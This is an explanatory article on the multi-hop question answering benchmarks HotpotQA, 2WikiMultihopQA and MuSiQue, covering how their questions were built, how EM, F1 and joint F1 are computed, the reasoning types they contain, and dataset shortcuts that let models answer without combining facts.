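# HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue: reasoning types and shortcuts in multi-hop question answering benchmarks

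## What multi-hop questions are and how answers are scored

Multi-hop question answering is a natural language processing task in which a system must combine facts from two or more texts to answer a question. The three most used benchmarks are HotpotQA (2018), 2WikiMultihopQA (2020) and MuSiQue (2021). All three draw on Wikipedia. Crowd workers wrote HotpotQA's questions, a program generated 2WikiMultihopQA's by filling templates with database facts, and workers merged chains of simple questions into longer ones for MuSiQue. Researchers still test new language models and search systems on these benchmarks in 2026, but it is less clear what a high score means, because some questions can be answered in an easier way than intended.

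A typical HotpotQA question, which Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *HOTPOTQA*, print as an example, reads: "Which team does the player named 2015 Diamond Head Classic's MVP play for?" The Diamond Head Classic is a college basketball tournament. Its Wikipedia paragraph gives the most valuable player of 2015 as Buddy Hield, and the paragraph on Hield gives his team as the Sacramento Kings. So there are two steps, or hops: find the player, then look up the player's team. Hield is the bridge entity, the person, place or thing that the question describes without naming and that links one text to the next. A question of this build is a bridge question. (The right answer is whatever the benchmark's copy of Wikipedia, from October 2017, has in it, even if the player has since changed teams.)

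Such a question is easy to split into single-hop sub-questions. The first might be "Who was MVP of the 2015 Diamond Head Classic?" and the second "Which team does #1 play for?", where #1 stands for the answer to the first. MuSiQue includes sub-questions in this form, and *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) uses them to train a language model. HotpotQA has none, so anyone who wants to check the intermediate step has to write them first.

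Comparison and intersection questions are also common. A comparison question requires looking up the same property of two entities and comparing the values, as in "Did the rock bands LostAlone and Guster have the same number of members?" An intersection question asks for the one entity that meets several conditions, such as the former Pittsburgh Pirates player nicknamed "The Cobra" (Dave Parker). Yang and colleagues call intersection questions Type II. In a comparison question, unlike the Hield question, neither lookup depends on the other, though both questions count as two hops.

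The word "hop" is used loosely. *Natural Language Reasoning, A Survey* (2023) counts hops by the number of texts a reader needs, not the number of inferences. Mavi, Jangra and Jatowt (2022), in *A Survey on Multi-hop Question Answering and Generation*, note that over long documents a hop can mean a move between sections. In their own definition, they require at least two supporting texts that together entail the answer, and call each step of the reasoning chain through those texts a hop. In the three benchmarks, a hop nearly always means looking up one fact.

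### The texts that come with a question

A question's gold paragraphs are the ones its makers marked as necessary. For the Hield question, these are the paragraph on the tournament and the one on the player. Distractor paragraphs are ones the makers added to the context although the answer does not need them. In the distractor setting, the system gets a short, fixed list of both kinds in shuffled order. HotpotQA's distractors are the eight Wikipedia paragraphs returned by a search for words and word pairs that overlap with the question.

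| Benchmark | Paragraphs per question | Gold paragraphs among them | Evidence marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 10 | 2 | sentences |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 10 | 2 or 4 | sentences and fact triples |
| MuSiQue | 20 | 2 to 4 | paragraphs, with sub-questions and their answers |

In the open-domain setting, called fullwiki in HotpotQA, the system gets no list and must search the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles, more than five million of them. This is much harder for bridge questions, because a search for "Diamond Head Classic" is unlikely to return the page on Hield. Yang and colleagues ran the same baseline model in both settings. Its answer score (F1, explained below) fell from 59.09 to 30.42 out of 100 on bridge questions, but only from 55.05 to 50.70 on comparison questions, which usually name both entities. Many recent experiments use a setup between these two. *The Reasoning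 Bottleneck in Graph-RAG* (2026), for instance, pools the paragraphs of 500 sampled questions per benchmark and has the system search the pool.

The marked evidence is called supporting facts. In HotpotQA, these are individual sentences that the crowd workers picked out when they wrote the question. *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (Ho, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020), which introduced 2WikiMultihopQA, added triples that state each step of the reasoning. For a question about the paternal grandfather of the 7th Earl of Exeter, one triple lists the 6th Earl as his father and another lists the 5th Earl as the 6th Earl's father. MuSiQue marks whole paragraphs as support.

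### Exact match, F1 and joint F1

Both standard answer scores come from SQuAD, an earlier test that Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, built from single paragraphs. Exact match (EM) is 1 if the answer agrees fully with the reference answer and 0 otherwise. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. HotpotQA's scoring script, *hotpot_evaluate_v1.py*, first lowercases both strings and strips punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". It then counts the words in common. Precision P is the share of the system's words that occur in the reference, recall R is the share of the reference's words that the system produced, and

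F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

*Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts* (Jiang and Bansal, 2019) discusses a HotpotQA question that asks what the father of the goalkeeper Kasper Schmeichel was voted in 1992 by the IFFHS, a football statistics body. The reference answer is "World's Best Goalkeeper". If a system answers "Best Goalkeeper", both of its words are in the reference, so P = 1. It has two of the reference's three words, so R = 2/3, and F1 = (2 × 1 × 2/3) / (1 + 2/3) = 0.8. EM is 0. The benchmark score is the average over all questions, usually on a scale of 100.

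F1 gives partial credit for shared words regardless of their importance. "World's Best Defender" is wrong, yet it shares two of its three words with the three-word reference and earns an F1 of 0.67. A correct answer loses points for extra words. Yes/no questions get no partial credit, so "Yes, both had three members" scores zero against the reference "yes". On SQuAD, Rajpurkar and colleagues measured human performance at 77.0 EM and 86.8 F1, and attributed most of the mismatches to inessential words, such as "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough".

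HotpotQA also scores the evidence. The system lists the sentences it takes to be the supporting facts, and the script computes precision and recall on that list. Joint F1 then combines answer and evidence by multiplication:

P(joint) = P(answer) × P(support)

R(joint) = R(answer) × R(support)

Joint F1 = 2 × P(joint) × R(joint) / (P(joint) + R(joint)).

Suppose the system that answered "Best Goalkeeper" also returned one of the two supporting sentences and no others. Its support precision is 1 and its support recall is 1/2, so its support F1 is 0.67. Joint precision is 1, and joint recall is the answer recall times the support recall, 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. Joint F1 is therefore 0.5, lower than either the answer F1 or the support F1. Joint EM is 1 only if the answer and the supporting sentences are both exactly right.

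In the distractor setting, the baseline of Yang and colleagues had an answer F1 of 58.28 and a support F1 of 66.66, but a joint F1 of 40.86. They also tested crowd workers on 1,000 questions, who reached a joint F1 of 82.55 but a joint EM of only 52.30, partly because people differ over which sentences count as evidence. Ho and colleagues added a third factor, for the triples, to the product used in the joint score.

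Current language models answer in sentences, which lowers these scores even when the answer is correct. *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026) gives the example of "The country is Sweden", which gets an F1 of 0.40 against the reference "Sweden" (0.50 under HotpotQA's script, which drops the article). Changing only the answering prompt raised one model's F1 from 18.7 to 52.9 out of 100 on LoCoMo, a test with questions about long conversations. The paper predicts a smaller effect on HotpotQA, where reference answers are a few words long.

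Some researchers have therefore switched measures. *Beyond Retrieval Failure* (2026) scores all three benchmarks by containment, meaning whether the reference answer appears anywhere in the output, and by having a second language model judge the output. Both measures can make errors. An output that names both "World's Best Defender" and "World's Best Goalkeeper" passes the containment test whichever is correct. *Causal Memory Policy* (2026) found that its judging protocol counted refusals to answer as correct between 11% and 65% of the time, depending on the system, and that 20 rescorings of the same 50 outputs gave accuracies from 0.30 to 0.38. Exact match, however, may reject correct answers. In *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026), which used invented facts instead of these benchmarks, a judge accepted 32% of 171,228 answers that failed exact match.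 A HotpotQA score from 2026 may thus measure something different from one published in 2019, and comparing the two requires checking how each was scored.

### What came before

SQuAD has 107,785 questions, each on one Wikipedia paragraph, and a reader can answer most of them by matching the question to a single sentence. Later datasets required several texts and drew their questions from knowledge bases, which store facts as triples of subject, relation and object. In *Constructing Datasets for Multi-hop Reading Comprehension Across Documents*, Welbl, Stenetorp and Riedel (2017) built WikiHop by taking triples from the database Wikidata and leaving out the last slot, as in (Hanging Gardens of Mumbai, country, ?). The system reads linked articles, one of which places the gardens in Mumbai and another Mumbai in India, then picks from a list of countries. In *The Web as a Knowledge-base for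 Answering Complex Questions*, Talmor and Berant (2018) built ComplexWebQuestions by automatically extending queries to the database Freebase and paying workers to rephrase the results, which gave 34,689 questions. One asks for the city that hosted Euro 2012 and is the birthplace of the author of *Without End* (Lviv). Yang and colleagues objected that a fixed database schema limits what such questions can be about and that these datasets supply the answer without the evidence for it, and they created HotpotQA to address both problems.

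### Shortcuts

A shortcut is any way of reaching the correct answer that skips at least one intended hop. *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (Min, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard example, a HotpotQA question that asks for the "former name of the animal" whose habitat the Réserve Naturelle Lomako Yokokala protects. The intended route goes from the paragraph on the Lomako Forest Reserve in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which mentions bonobos, to the paragraph on the bonobo, which describes it as "formerly called the pygmy chimpanzee".

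Eight distractors accompany these two. They describe other nature reserves, a national park, a wildlife refuge in Louisiana, a commune in Provence with fossil beds and a few Caribbean islets. One islet has tortoises in its name and another has goats living on it, but only the bonobo paragraph is about an animal. A reader can skip the Congolese reserve, look for an animal with a former name, and get the right answer. The method of choosing distractors explains much of this. The search matched the words of the question, so "Réserve Naturelle" brought in more reserves instead of the animals that would have made the shortcut harder to use.

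The bonobo paragraph does not strictly prove the answer, because it doesn't connect bonobos to Lomako. A reader can find the answer by elimination, but only if the list contains no other candidate. Min and colleagues conclude that the need for multi-hop reasoning depends on both the question and the supplied texts. Adding a paragraph about another renamed species to the list makes the first hop necessary again. The open-domain setting adds such competing paragraphs on a large scale, but Min and colleagues' word-matching search failed to find the bonobo paragraph at all, since the question never mentions bonobos.

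A system earns full marks for "pygmy chimpanzee" however it found the answer, so the score doesn't show whether it combined the facts. Jiang and Bansal make the same point about the Schmeichel question, where the words "voted", "IFFHS" and "1992" lead straight to the right sentence without the system having to find out who the father is. *ARBOR* (2026), a paper on training search agents, describes 2WikiMultihopQA as a dataset in which every question "requires genuine multi-hop inference". A reader who accepts that would take a higher score as evidence that a system combines facts better.

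A system could still get a perfect joint F1, which scores the evidence as well as the answer, without using one paragraph to find the other. It could pick the reserve paragraph because it contains "Lomako" and the bonobo paragraph because it contains "formerly called", then return the right sentence from each. This is called disconnected reasoning, and Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) designed the *MuSiQue* benchmark to prevent it.

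WikiHop had earlier shown a different kind of shortcut. Welbl and colleagues noticed that if the article on London was among the supplied texts, the answer was probably the United Kingdom, whatever the question. A model built to exploit such coincidences could have reached 74.6% accuracy, so they removed the affected examples, which cut the training set from about 528,000 examples to 44,000. A large language model may not need the texts at all. If its training data covered bonobos, it can answer a question about them closed-book, meaning from what it learned in training.

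## HotpotQA: questions written by crowd workers about linked articles

Yang and colleagues wanted people, not a program, to write HotpotQA's questions, and they wanted every question to need two paragraphs. In pilot studies they simply gave crowd workers arbitrary sets of paragraphs. This went badly, because for most sets nobody can think of a sensible question that connects them. Much of the effort therefore went into choosing good pairs of paragraphs before any worker saw them. (The name comes from a hot pot restaurant, where the first three authors arrived at the main idea.)

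### Linked paragraphs and bridge pages

HotpotQA draws on the first paragraph of every article in the English Wikipedia as of October 1, 2017. These paragraphs contain many facts to ask about, and a hyperlink in one of them usually reflects a real relation between the subjects of the two articles. Yang and colleagues built a directed graph from all these links, in which an edge (a, b) means that the first paragraph of article a links to article b.

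The HotpotQA paper gives the example question "when was the singer and songwriter of Radiohead born?" Article a, on Radiohead, links to article b, on Thom Yorke, which gives his date of birth. Yorke is the bridge entity. The subject of a linked page can usually serve as the bridge.

Some pages work poorly as bridges. Many unrelated articles link to country pages, and few crowd workers could write a good question about IPv4, an internet protocol. The researchers therefore limited the bridge page b to a hand-picked set. They drew up 591 categories from Wikipedia's lists of popular pages, sampled linked pairs from each, checked by hand whether a multi-hop question was possible, and kept the categories where it usually was. As a result, HotpotQA leans towards well-known subjects, which are also more likely to appear in a language model's training data.

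### Comparison questions

Comparison questions don't need linked articles. For these, Yang and colleagues compiled 42 lists of similar entities, such as the highest mountains on Earth, and sampled two entities from the same list. A worker might then ask whether Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant played for more NBA teams.

The whole collection procedure is a short loop:

1. With probability 0.75, the program picks a random bridge page b and a random link (a, b) leading to it. A worker writes a question about the two paragraphs.
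2. Otherwise, it picks one of the 42 lists, with longer lists more likely, and two random entities from that list. Half the time the worker has to write a yes/no question comparing them, and half the time a comparison question whose answer is a piece of text.
3. In either case, the worker then marks the sentences that determine the answer.

With these settings, about 75% of the questions should come from links and 25% from lists. The public development set has 5,918 bridge questions (80%) and 1,487 comparison questions (20%), according to *Learning to Retrieve Reasoning Paths over Wikipedia Graph for Question Answering* (2019).

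HotpotQA includes yes/no questions because many comparison questions can be answered from only one of the two paragraphs. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with two rock bands, Iron Maiden from the UK and AC/DC from Australia. Anyone who reads that Iron Maiden is British can answer "Is Iron Maiden or AC/DC from the UK?" without the other paragraph, because the wording implies that only one of the bands qualifies. "Are Iron Maiden and AC/DC from the same country?" requires both paragraphs, since knowing where one band is from leaves both "yes" and "no" possible. The drawback is that a yes/no question has only two possible answers, so a system that guesses will often be right.

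The other half of the comparison questions still had this weakness. Answering "Who was born earlier, Emma Bull or Virginia Woolf?" strictly requires both birth dates, but a reader who finds only that Woolf was born in 1882 can make a good guess. *Learning to Retrieve Reasoning Paths*, which trained a system to pick paragraphs one after another, found comparison questions that can be answered from a single paragraph. For some of them, the system picked only that paragraph, which lowered its retrieval score.

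### What the workers saw

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, saw the two paragraphs in a chat-like interface that gave them hints and feedback. They were instructed to write a question that required reasoning about both paragraphs. They also had to use complete entity names so that most questions would be unambiguous without the paragraphs, as the open-domain setting requires.

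The researchers offered two kinds of bonus. One went to the workers who had written the most questions after every 200 examples, and the other was based on how many questions a worker wrote per hour. Neither depended on whether a question really needed two paragraphs to answer.

The paper by Yang and colleagues opens with an example of a worker's question, which draws on two paragraphs. The first is about *Return to Olympus*, the only album by the rock band Malfunkshun. The second is about Mother Love Bone, a Seattle band whose frontman, Andrew Wood, died days before the planned release of its debut album, "Apple". The question asks for the former band of the Mother Love Bone member who died just before "Apple" came out. The reader is meant to identify Wood in the second paragraph and then find his earlier band, Malfunkshun, in the first. The worker marked five sentences as supporting facts,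 two in the first paragraph and three in the second.

But the album paragraph nearly answers the question by itself. It mentions that Malfunkshun's lead singer was "later of Mother Love Bone" and died in 1990. The other paragraph only confirms that he died shortly before "Apple" came out. So a question that looks like a two-step chain, with supporting facts in both paragraphs, can still have a shortcut that a careful worker would probably miss.

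Workers never saw the distractor paragraphs, which the researchers added after each question was written. The researchers found them with bigram tf-idf, a word-matching search method that gives more weight to shared words and word pairs that are rare in the collection. *Multi-hop Reading Comprehension through Question Decomposition and Rescoring* (Min, Zhong and colleagues, 2019) also describes the distractors as collected separately from the question writing.

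The order of these steps matters a lot for shortcuts. A worker could check that neither of the two paragraphs gave the answer alone, but not whether any of the eight unseen paragraphs would contain a second plausible answer. The worker who wrote the Lomako question, for instance, could not know that the distractors would contain no other renamed animal.

### Types of reasoning

Yang and colleagues classified 100 questions from the dev and test sets by hand to find out what answering them requires.

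The largest group, 42%, consists of chains through a bridge entity (Type I), like the Buddy Hield question.

Comparison questions make up 27%. In the LostAlone and Guster example, one paragraph names three members of LostAlone and the other names three founding members of Guster. Neither states how many members the band has, so the reader has to count the names in each and compare the totals before answering "yes". Other comparisons involve dates or ages.

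Another 15% are intersection questions (Type II). For the question about "The Cobra", the first paragraph lists John Milner, Dave Parker and Rod Scurry among current and former Pittsburgh Pirates, and the second gives Parker's nickname. The nickname alone is enough to find the answer unless someone else in the ten paragraphs shares it.

In 6% of the questions, the reader infers a property of one thing through another that shares it (Type III). The example is "What city is the Marine Air Control Group 28 located in?" According to one paragraph, a Marine Corps unit is based at the Cherry Point air station, and according to the other, the station is in Havelock, North Carolina. The station links the two paragraphs, much as a bridge entity does in a chain question. But the Hield question describes its bridge entity ("the player named 2015 Diamond Head Classic's MVP"), while this question doesn't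 mention the station, so the reader has to discover that it is relevant.

Two percent of the questions need more than two supporting facts. One asks which other towns merged into the ward that gave the Japanese electronics chain Yodobashi Camera its name. The reader has to identify the chain from a description, find the ward it was named after, and then look up the towns, which are Okubo, Totsuka and Ochiai. The remaining questions either need only one of the two paragraphs (6%) or have no answer in the text (2%).

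There are two similar counts to set beside this one. The researchers also classified 100 questions from the two harder parts of the training data, and Min, Zhong and colleagues classified 200 dev questions. The table gives all three as percentages of the whole sample. (Min, Zhong and colleagues reported shares of the 184 questions they considered multi-hop, so the figures here are converted.)

| Reasoning type | Yang and colleagues, 100 dev and test questions | Yang and colleagues, 100 training questions | Min, Zhong and colleagues, 200 dev questions |
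|---|---|---|---|
| Chain through a bridge entity | 42 | 38 | 43 |
| Comparison | 27 | 20 | 20 |
| Intersection | 15 | 29 | 21 |
| Property inferred through a bridge entity | 6 | 2 | no separate category |
| Other | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| Single-hop or unanswerable | 8 | 4 | 8 |

These shares are rough because the samples are small. If the true share of intersection questions were 15%, a sample of 100 could easily contain 8 to 22 of them. The 27% for comparison questions is probably somewhat high, since the files label only 20% of dev questions as comparison. Later papers often omit these caveats. *HopWeaver* (2025), on generating multi-hop questions automatically, lists 42% bridge, 27% comparison, 15% intersection and 16% other next to HotpotQA's full size of 112,779 questions, as if the shares described the entire dataset. The 16% includes the single-hop and unanswerable questions.

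Both teams put the share of real multi-hop questions at 92%. They judged whether a question requires two facts, without considering whether the ten supplied paragraphs allow a shortcut. Min and colleagues took the distractors into account in 2019 and found many more bridge questions answerable in one hop.

Yang and colleagues also classified 100 answers. Thirty were people, 13 were groups or organisations, 10 were places, 9 were dates, 8 were numbers, 8 were works of art and 6 were "yes" or "no". Since most answers are names, the question word often narrows the search. If a question begins with "who", a model can ignore every paragraph that doesn't mention a person.

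### Intersection questions under the bridge label

The data files have only two labels for question type, "bridge" for a question about a linked pair and "comparison" for a question about two entities from a list. Min, Zhong and colleagues point out that these labels reflect how the researchers collected a question, not the reasoning it requires.

Intersection questions can come from linked pairs because the collection loop asks the worker for a question about both paragraphs but doesn't require a chain. For example, one paragraph might list Pittsburgh Pirates players and a linked one might be about Dave Parker. The worker can write a chain question by describing Parker without naming him and asking for another fact about him, or an intersection question by taking one fact about him from each paragraph and asking who he is. HotpotQA labels both types "bridge".

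One example comes from *XHotpotQA* (Barati, Ghafouri and Minaei-Bidgoli, 2026), a version of HotpotQA that translates the question and each paragraph into different languages. In English translation, the question asks which first-person science fantasy series for young adults has companion books about enslaved worlds and alien species. The answer is *Animorphs*. The paper presents this as a bridge question, but there is no intermediate entity to find. One paragraph describes a companion book and the other describes the series, and both give conditions on the same answer. The paragraph on the series matches "young adult", "science fantasy" and "first person" by itself.

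A system's score on "bridge" questions is therefore an average over two different tasks. In a chain, the second lookup depends on the result of the first. In an intersection question, neither lookup depends on the other, and a reader who finds an entity that meets one condition may well have the answer. Going by the samples above, the dev set has one intersection question for every two or three chains. Anyone who wants only the chains has to separate them some other way. *Generating Followup Questions for Interpretable Multi-hop Question Answering* (2020) describes a system that finds one fact and writes the next question from it. Intersection questions don't suit this method, but the paper notes that there is "no trivial way to exclude them from the dataset".

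### How a 2018 model decided which questions are hard

The workers produced 112,779 valid questions, which the researchers sorted by difficulty in two stages.

In the first stage, Yang and colleagues tried to separate out questions that needed only one paragraph. Because the most productive workers had written more than 70% of the data, the researchers read roughly 3 to 10 questions by each of them. If an overwhelming share of a worker's sample needed only one paragraph, they moved all of that worker's questions into a set called train-easy, which has 18,089 questions. Because they judged workers and not individual questions, train-easy is only "mostly" single-hop, and single-hop questions by other workers stayed in the rest of the data.

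In the second stage, the researchers built a question-answering model from the best techniques of the time and ran it on the remaining 94,690 questions with three-fold cross-validation. They split the questions into three parts, trained the model on two, tested it on the third, and rotated until each part had been the test part once. The 56,814 questions that the model answered correctly and with high confidence became train-medium. That is exactly 60% of the 94,690, so the researchers may have chosen the confidence cutoff to remove a fixed share. They called the other 37,876 questions hard and divided them at random.

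| Split | Questions | Selection |
|---|---|---|
| train-easy | 18,089 | written by workers whose questions mostly needed one paragraph |
| train-medium | 56,814 | the model answered correctly with high confidence |
| train-hard | 15,661 | hard |
| dev | 7,405 | hard |
| test, distractor setting | 7,405 | hard |
| test, open-domain setting | 7,405 | hard |

The distractor and open-domain tests use different questions. If they shared questions, anyone could have found the gold paragraphs for the open-domain test among the ten supplied for the distractor test. The training file on Hugging Face has 90,447 questions, 117 fewer than the total of the three training splits in the paper.

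Selecting the questions that a model got wrong changed the mix of reasoning types. By hand classification, intersection questions were 32% of train-medium but only 15% of dev, while the overall share of multi-hop questions hardly differed, at 93.3% and 92.0%. The 2018 model was evidently good at intersection questions, so the filter removed many of them, leaving a larger share of chains and comparisons. HotpotQA's dev and test sets are in this respect more demanding than the full collection. Percentages of reasoning types or shortcuts measured on dev may not hold for the training data.

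A question is labelled "hard" if one 2018 model, reading ten paragraphs, failed or was unsure, so the label is not a fixed property of the question. The difference between medium and hard questions almost disappears when a system has to search Wikipedia for the paragraphs. Yang and colleagues ran their word-matching search on 1,000 questions from each set, and the gold paragraphs had an average rank of 288 for train-medium, compared with 304 for dev and 286 for test, which contain only hard questions.

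This kind of filter also keeps bad questions. A model can fail because the reasoning is difficult, the question is ambiguous, or the reference answer is wrong, and the hard sets include questions of all three kinds.

### The 2018 baseline and human scores

The baseline was a recurrent neural network with attention, of a kind that did well on SQuAD. For each question, it first chose whether to answer "yes", "no" or with a span of text, and if it chose a span, it searched for the most probable one. The researchers also trained it to predict which sentences were supporting facts. On the development set in the distractor setting, it reached an exact match of 44.44 and an F1 of 58.28.

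They then varied the training data and the input to see how each affected F1. Without training on supporting facts, F1 fell to 56.19. Leaving out train-easy as well lowered it to 55.12, and leaving out train-medium too lowered it to 43.61, so the questions the model found easy were still useful for training. F1 rose to 63.58 when the model read only the two gold paragraphs and to 66.98 when it read only the supporting sentences, which was still far from a perfect score.

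To estimate human performance, the researchers took 1,000 questions from the dev and test sets and had at least three additional workers answer each. They treated the original worker's answer as the prediction and scored it against whichever new answer matched best. Human F1 was 91.40 and exact match was 83.60. On the same questions, the baseline's F1 was 68.99 with all ten paragraphs and 74.67 with only the gold ones.

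The human score of 91.40 measures how well other people agree with a question's writer, because Yang and colleagues treated the writer's own answer as the prediction. The writer saw only the two gold paragraphs, so the score doesn't measure how well someone would do when reading ten shuffled paragraphs for the first time. The upper bound of 98.77 is more lenient. It comes from scoring every worker's answer against all the others and keeping the highest match for each question, so on nearly every question at least two people gave almost the same answer.

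Models improved quickly at first. On the official HotpotQA leaderboard, the baseline has an F1 of 59.02 on the distractor test set. An entry from April 2019 that used BERT, a pretrained language model from Google, reached 73.31, and by December 2019 the best entry was at 82.19. Progress then slowed, and the top entry, from August 2023, has 85.04.

Some of what remained was due to the questions themselves. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, gave 250 HotpotQA questions to several strong language models and checked by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They discarded 66 of the 250 as badly written, usually because the question was too open for anyone to list all the acceptable answers. In another 6, the reference answer was wrong. The 2018 estimate that 2% of questions were unanswerable is much lower, but it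 covers only questions that the text doesn't answer, not those with too many answers.

Many of the questions they kept needed more accepted answers. One asks which Mexican and American film actress has Ethel Houbiers as her French voice, and the reference is "Salma Hayek Pinault". "Salma Hayek" is just as correct but fails exact match and gets an F1 of 0.8. The cleaned set on the project's Hugging Face data page has 183 questions, one fewer than in the paper, and 89 of them have revised answers.

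Vendrow and colleagues attribute 91% of models' errors on the original questions to faults in the benchmark. On the 184 cleaned questions, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no errors, and the weakest of the 24 models they tested made ten.

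## 2WikiMultihopQA: questions generated from a knowledge base

Nobody could check whether every question written by HotpotQA's crowd workers needed two paragraphs. Ho and colleagues tried to solve this in 2WikiMultihopQA by having a program write the questions. Because the program starts from known facts, it can test each question against fixed rules and store the steps that lead to the answer. 2WikiMultihopQA has 192,606 questions, the most of the three benchmarks.

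### From database facts to a question

The facts are triples from Wikidata, a collaboratively edited database. Wikidata links its entities to their Wikipedia articles, and the program uses each article's summary as the paragraph on that entity.

Ho and colleagues explain the method with the film *La La Land*. Wikidata has these two triples:

(La La Land, distributor, Summit Entertainment)

(Summit Entertainment, founded by, Bernd Eichinger)

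Summit Entertainment is the object of one triple and the subject of the other, so it can serve as the bridge entity. To find such pairs, the program picks a random entity from a group such as films and collects the entity's triples whose relation is on a predefined list. It then does the same for each of their objects, which produces a set of two-step chains. A hand-written template turns the chain through Summit Entertainment into the question "Who is the founder of the company that distributed La La Land film?", and the answer is the last entity, Bernd Eichinger.

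Before it accepts the question, the program fetches the summaries of the film and the company and checks that:

1. the film's summary mentions Summit Entertainment, so that a reader can get from the film to the company;
2. the company's summary mentions Bernd Eichinger, so that the text contains the answer;
3. the film's summary doesn't mention Bernd Eichinger, because a reader could then answer from that paragraph alone;
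4. the company's summary doesn't mention *La La Land*, because a search for the film's title would then lead straight to the answer.

HotpotQA's question about the band Malfunkshun would fail a check like the last one, because the paragraph with the answer also names Mother Love Bone, the band the question starts from.

The checks cover only names in the two gold paragraphs, so they can't detect that a reader might find the founder without knowing the distributor. If only one of the ten paragraphs is about a company with a named founder, the words "founder of the company" are enough to find it, much as "former name of the animal" was enough to find the bonobo.

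The choice of distractors is meant to make this harder. Ho and colleagues used the same word-matching search as HotpotQA to retrieve the 50 Wikipedia paragraphs most similar to the question, then selected eight according to the entity types of the gold paragraphs. For the *La La Land* question, this favours other films and other companies. For the Lomako reserve, it would have favoured animals as well as reserves. But the 50 paragraphs all share words with the question, and the *La La Land* question names the film and not the company, so they may include few other companies.

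### Templates for comparison questions

For comparison questions, the program picks two random entities from the same group and lists the relations they share, such as date of birth. It uses a relation only if each entity's value for it appears in that entity's summary.

Ho and colleagues based the templates on HotpotQA. They used software to replace the names in all 17,456 comparison questions from its training data with labels such as "person", then wrote their own templates from the resulting patterns, covering popular kinds of entity. They discarded every template that produced questions answerable from one paragraph, and also those whose questions might or might not need a second paragraph, depending on the supplied texts. This rule should exclude questions such as "Is Iron Maiden or AC/DC from the UK?"

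Two random entities rarely have the same nationality or birthplace, so most of the yes/no questions initially had the answer "no". The researchers then balanced the yes and no answers. They also discarded questions that had more than one correct answer according to Wikidata.

### The four types

| Type | Example | Questions | Share | Gold paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional | Why did the founder of Versus die? | 86,979 | 45.2% | 2 |
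| Comparison | Who lived longer, Theodor Haecker or Harry Vaughan Watkins? | 57,989 | 30.1% | 2 |
| Bridge-comparison | Which movie has the director born first, La La Land or Tenet? | 40,160 | 20.8% | 4 |
| Inference | Who is the grandchild of Dambar Shah? | 7,478 | 3.9% | 2 |

Compositional questions link facts through a bridge entity, like HotpotQA's Buddy Hield question. In the example, a reader has to find out that Gianni Versace founded the fashion line Versus and then look up how he died.

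Inference questions are also chains, but the wording doesn't mention the intermediate step. One question asks for the grandchild of Dambar Shah. A paragraph names Krishna Shah as Dambar's son, and another names Rudra Shah as Krishna's son, so the reader has to know that a grandchild is a child's child. The program uses 28 logical rules of this kind. For example, a spouse's mother is a mother-in-law. AMIE, a system that finds such rules in databases, proposed the candidates, and the researchers checked them by hand. The closest match in HotpotQA is the small group of Type III questions, where the reader infers a property through an unmentioned bridge, as in the question about Marine Air Control Group 28.

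Inference questions are rare because many of them had several correct answers, and the researchers removed those. This filter relies on Wikidata being complete. If Wikidata lists only one of a person's three grandchildren, a question asking for that person's grandchild stays in the dataset with one accepted answer.

Comparison questions work as they do in HotpotQA, but bridge-comparison questions have no real counterpart there. To compare the ages of the directors of *La La Land* and *Tenet*, a reader needs to identify each film's director and look up both dates of birth. These four lookups use four paragraphs, so bridge-comparison questions come with only six distractors.

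2WikiMultihopQA has no intersection questions, which ask for the one entity that meets several conditions. Its questions follow chains or compare two entities. A score on its compositional questions therefore measures performance on chains alone, whereas HotpotQA's "bridge" questions also include intersections. *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (2025), a study of reasoning errors that sampled questions from all three benchmarks, had to add intersection as a fifth type to the four in the table.

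### How a single-hop model split the data

Like HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA used a model to decide which questions were hard enough for testing. The model was a single-hop version of BERT that reads each paragraph separately and cannot combine information from two. Ho and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation, so the model answered every question without having seen it in training.

Its average F1 was 86.7. It solved 154,878 questions (80% of the total), which became train-medium. The researchers split the other 37,728 into three equal parts, balancing the question types.

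| Split | Questions | Selection |
|---|---|---|
| train-medium | 154,878 | the single-hop model solved them |
| train-hard | 12,576 | the single-hop model failed |
| dev | 12,576 | the single-hop model failed |
| test | 12,576 | the single-hop model failed |

According to the paper's abstract, the templates and the generation procedure guarantee the multi-hop steps. They make it very likely that a two-step path to the answer exists, but a model that couldn't follow such a path still answered four out of five questions correctly, so most questions didn't require one. Neither the four checks on names nor the distractors prevented this. The dev and test sets are harder mainly because the researchers removed the questions that the model had solved.

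Some of the model's correct answers must be guesses. Comparison questions of both kinds, which together make up 51% of the dataset, have only two possible answers, either yes or no or one of two named entities. Random guessing would get half of them right. *ConRAG* (2026), a paper on finding links between entities, counts 6,785 compositional and inference questions in the dev set, which leaves 5,791 comparisons. If train-hard and test have the same mix as the dev set, the model solved about 82% of the comparisons (failing on about 17,400 of 98,149) and about 78% of the chains.

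One paragraph is often enough to make a good guess on a comparison question, as with Virginia Woolf's early birth date in HotpotQA. The model also trained on thousands of questions from the same templates, so it could learn which guesses tend to be correct.

The selection has a strange effect on the test scores. Ho and colleagues trained a baseline adapted from HotpotQA's and tested it on each type:

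| Type | Answer EM | Answer F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Compositional | 50.40 | 59.94 |
| Inference | 41.10 | 62.60 |
| Comparison | 26.49 | 27.86 |
| Bridge-comparison | 18.47 | 20.45 |

On both kinds of comparison, the baseline did far worse than a coin toss, probably because the test set contains the questions where the single-hop model guessed wrong. A new model that learns similar guesses from the training data, 92% of which the single-hop model had solved, will tend to get the same questions wrong. A low score on these comparisons shows that the usual guess fails, not that they need more reasoning than other questions.

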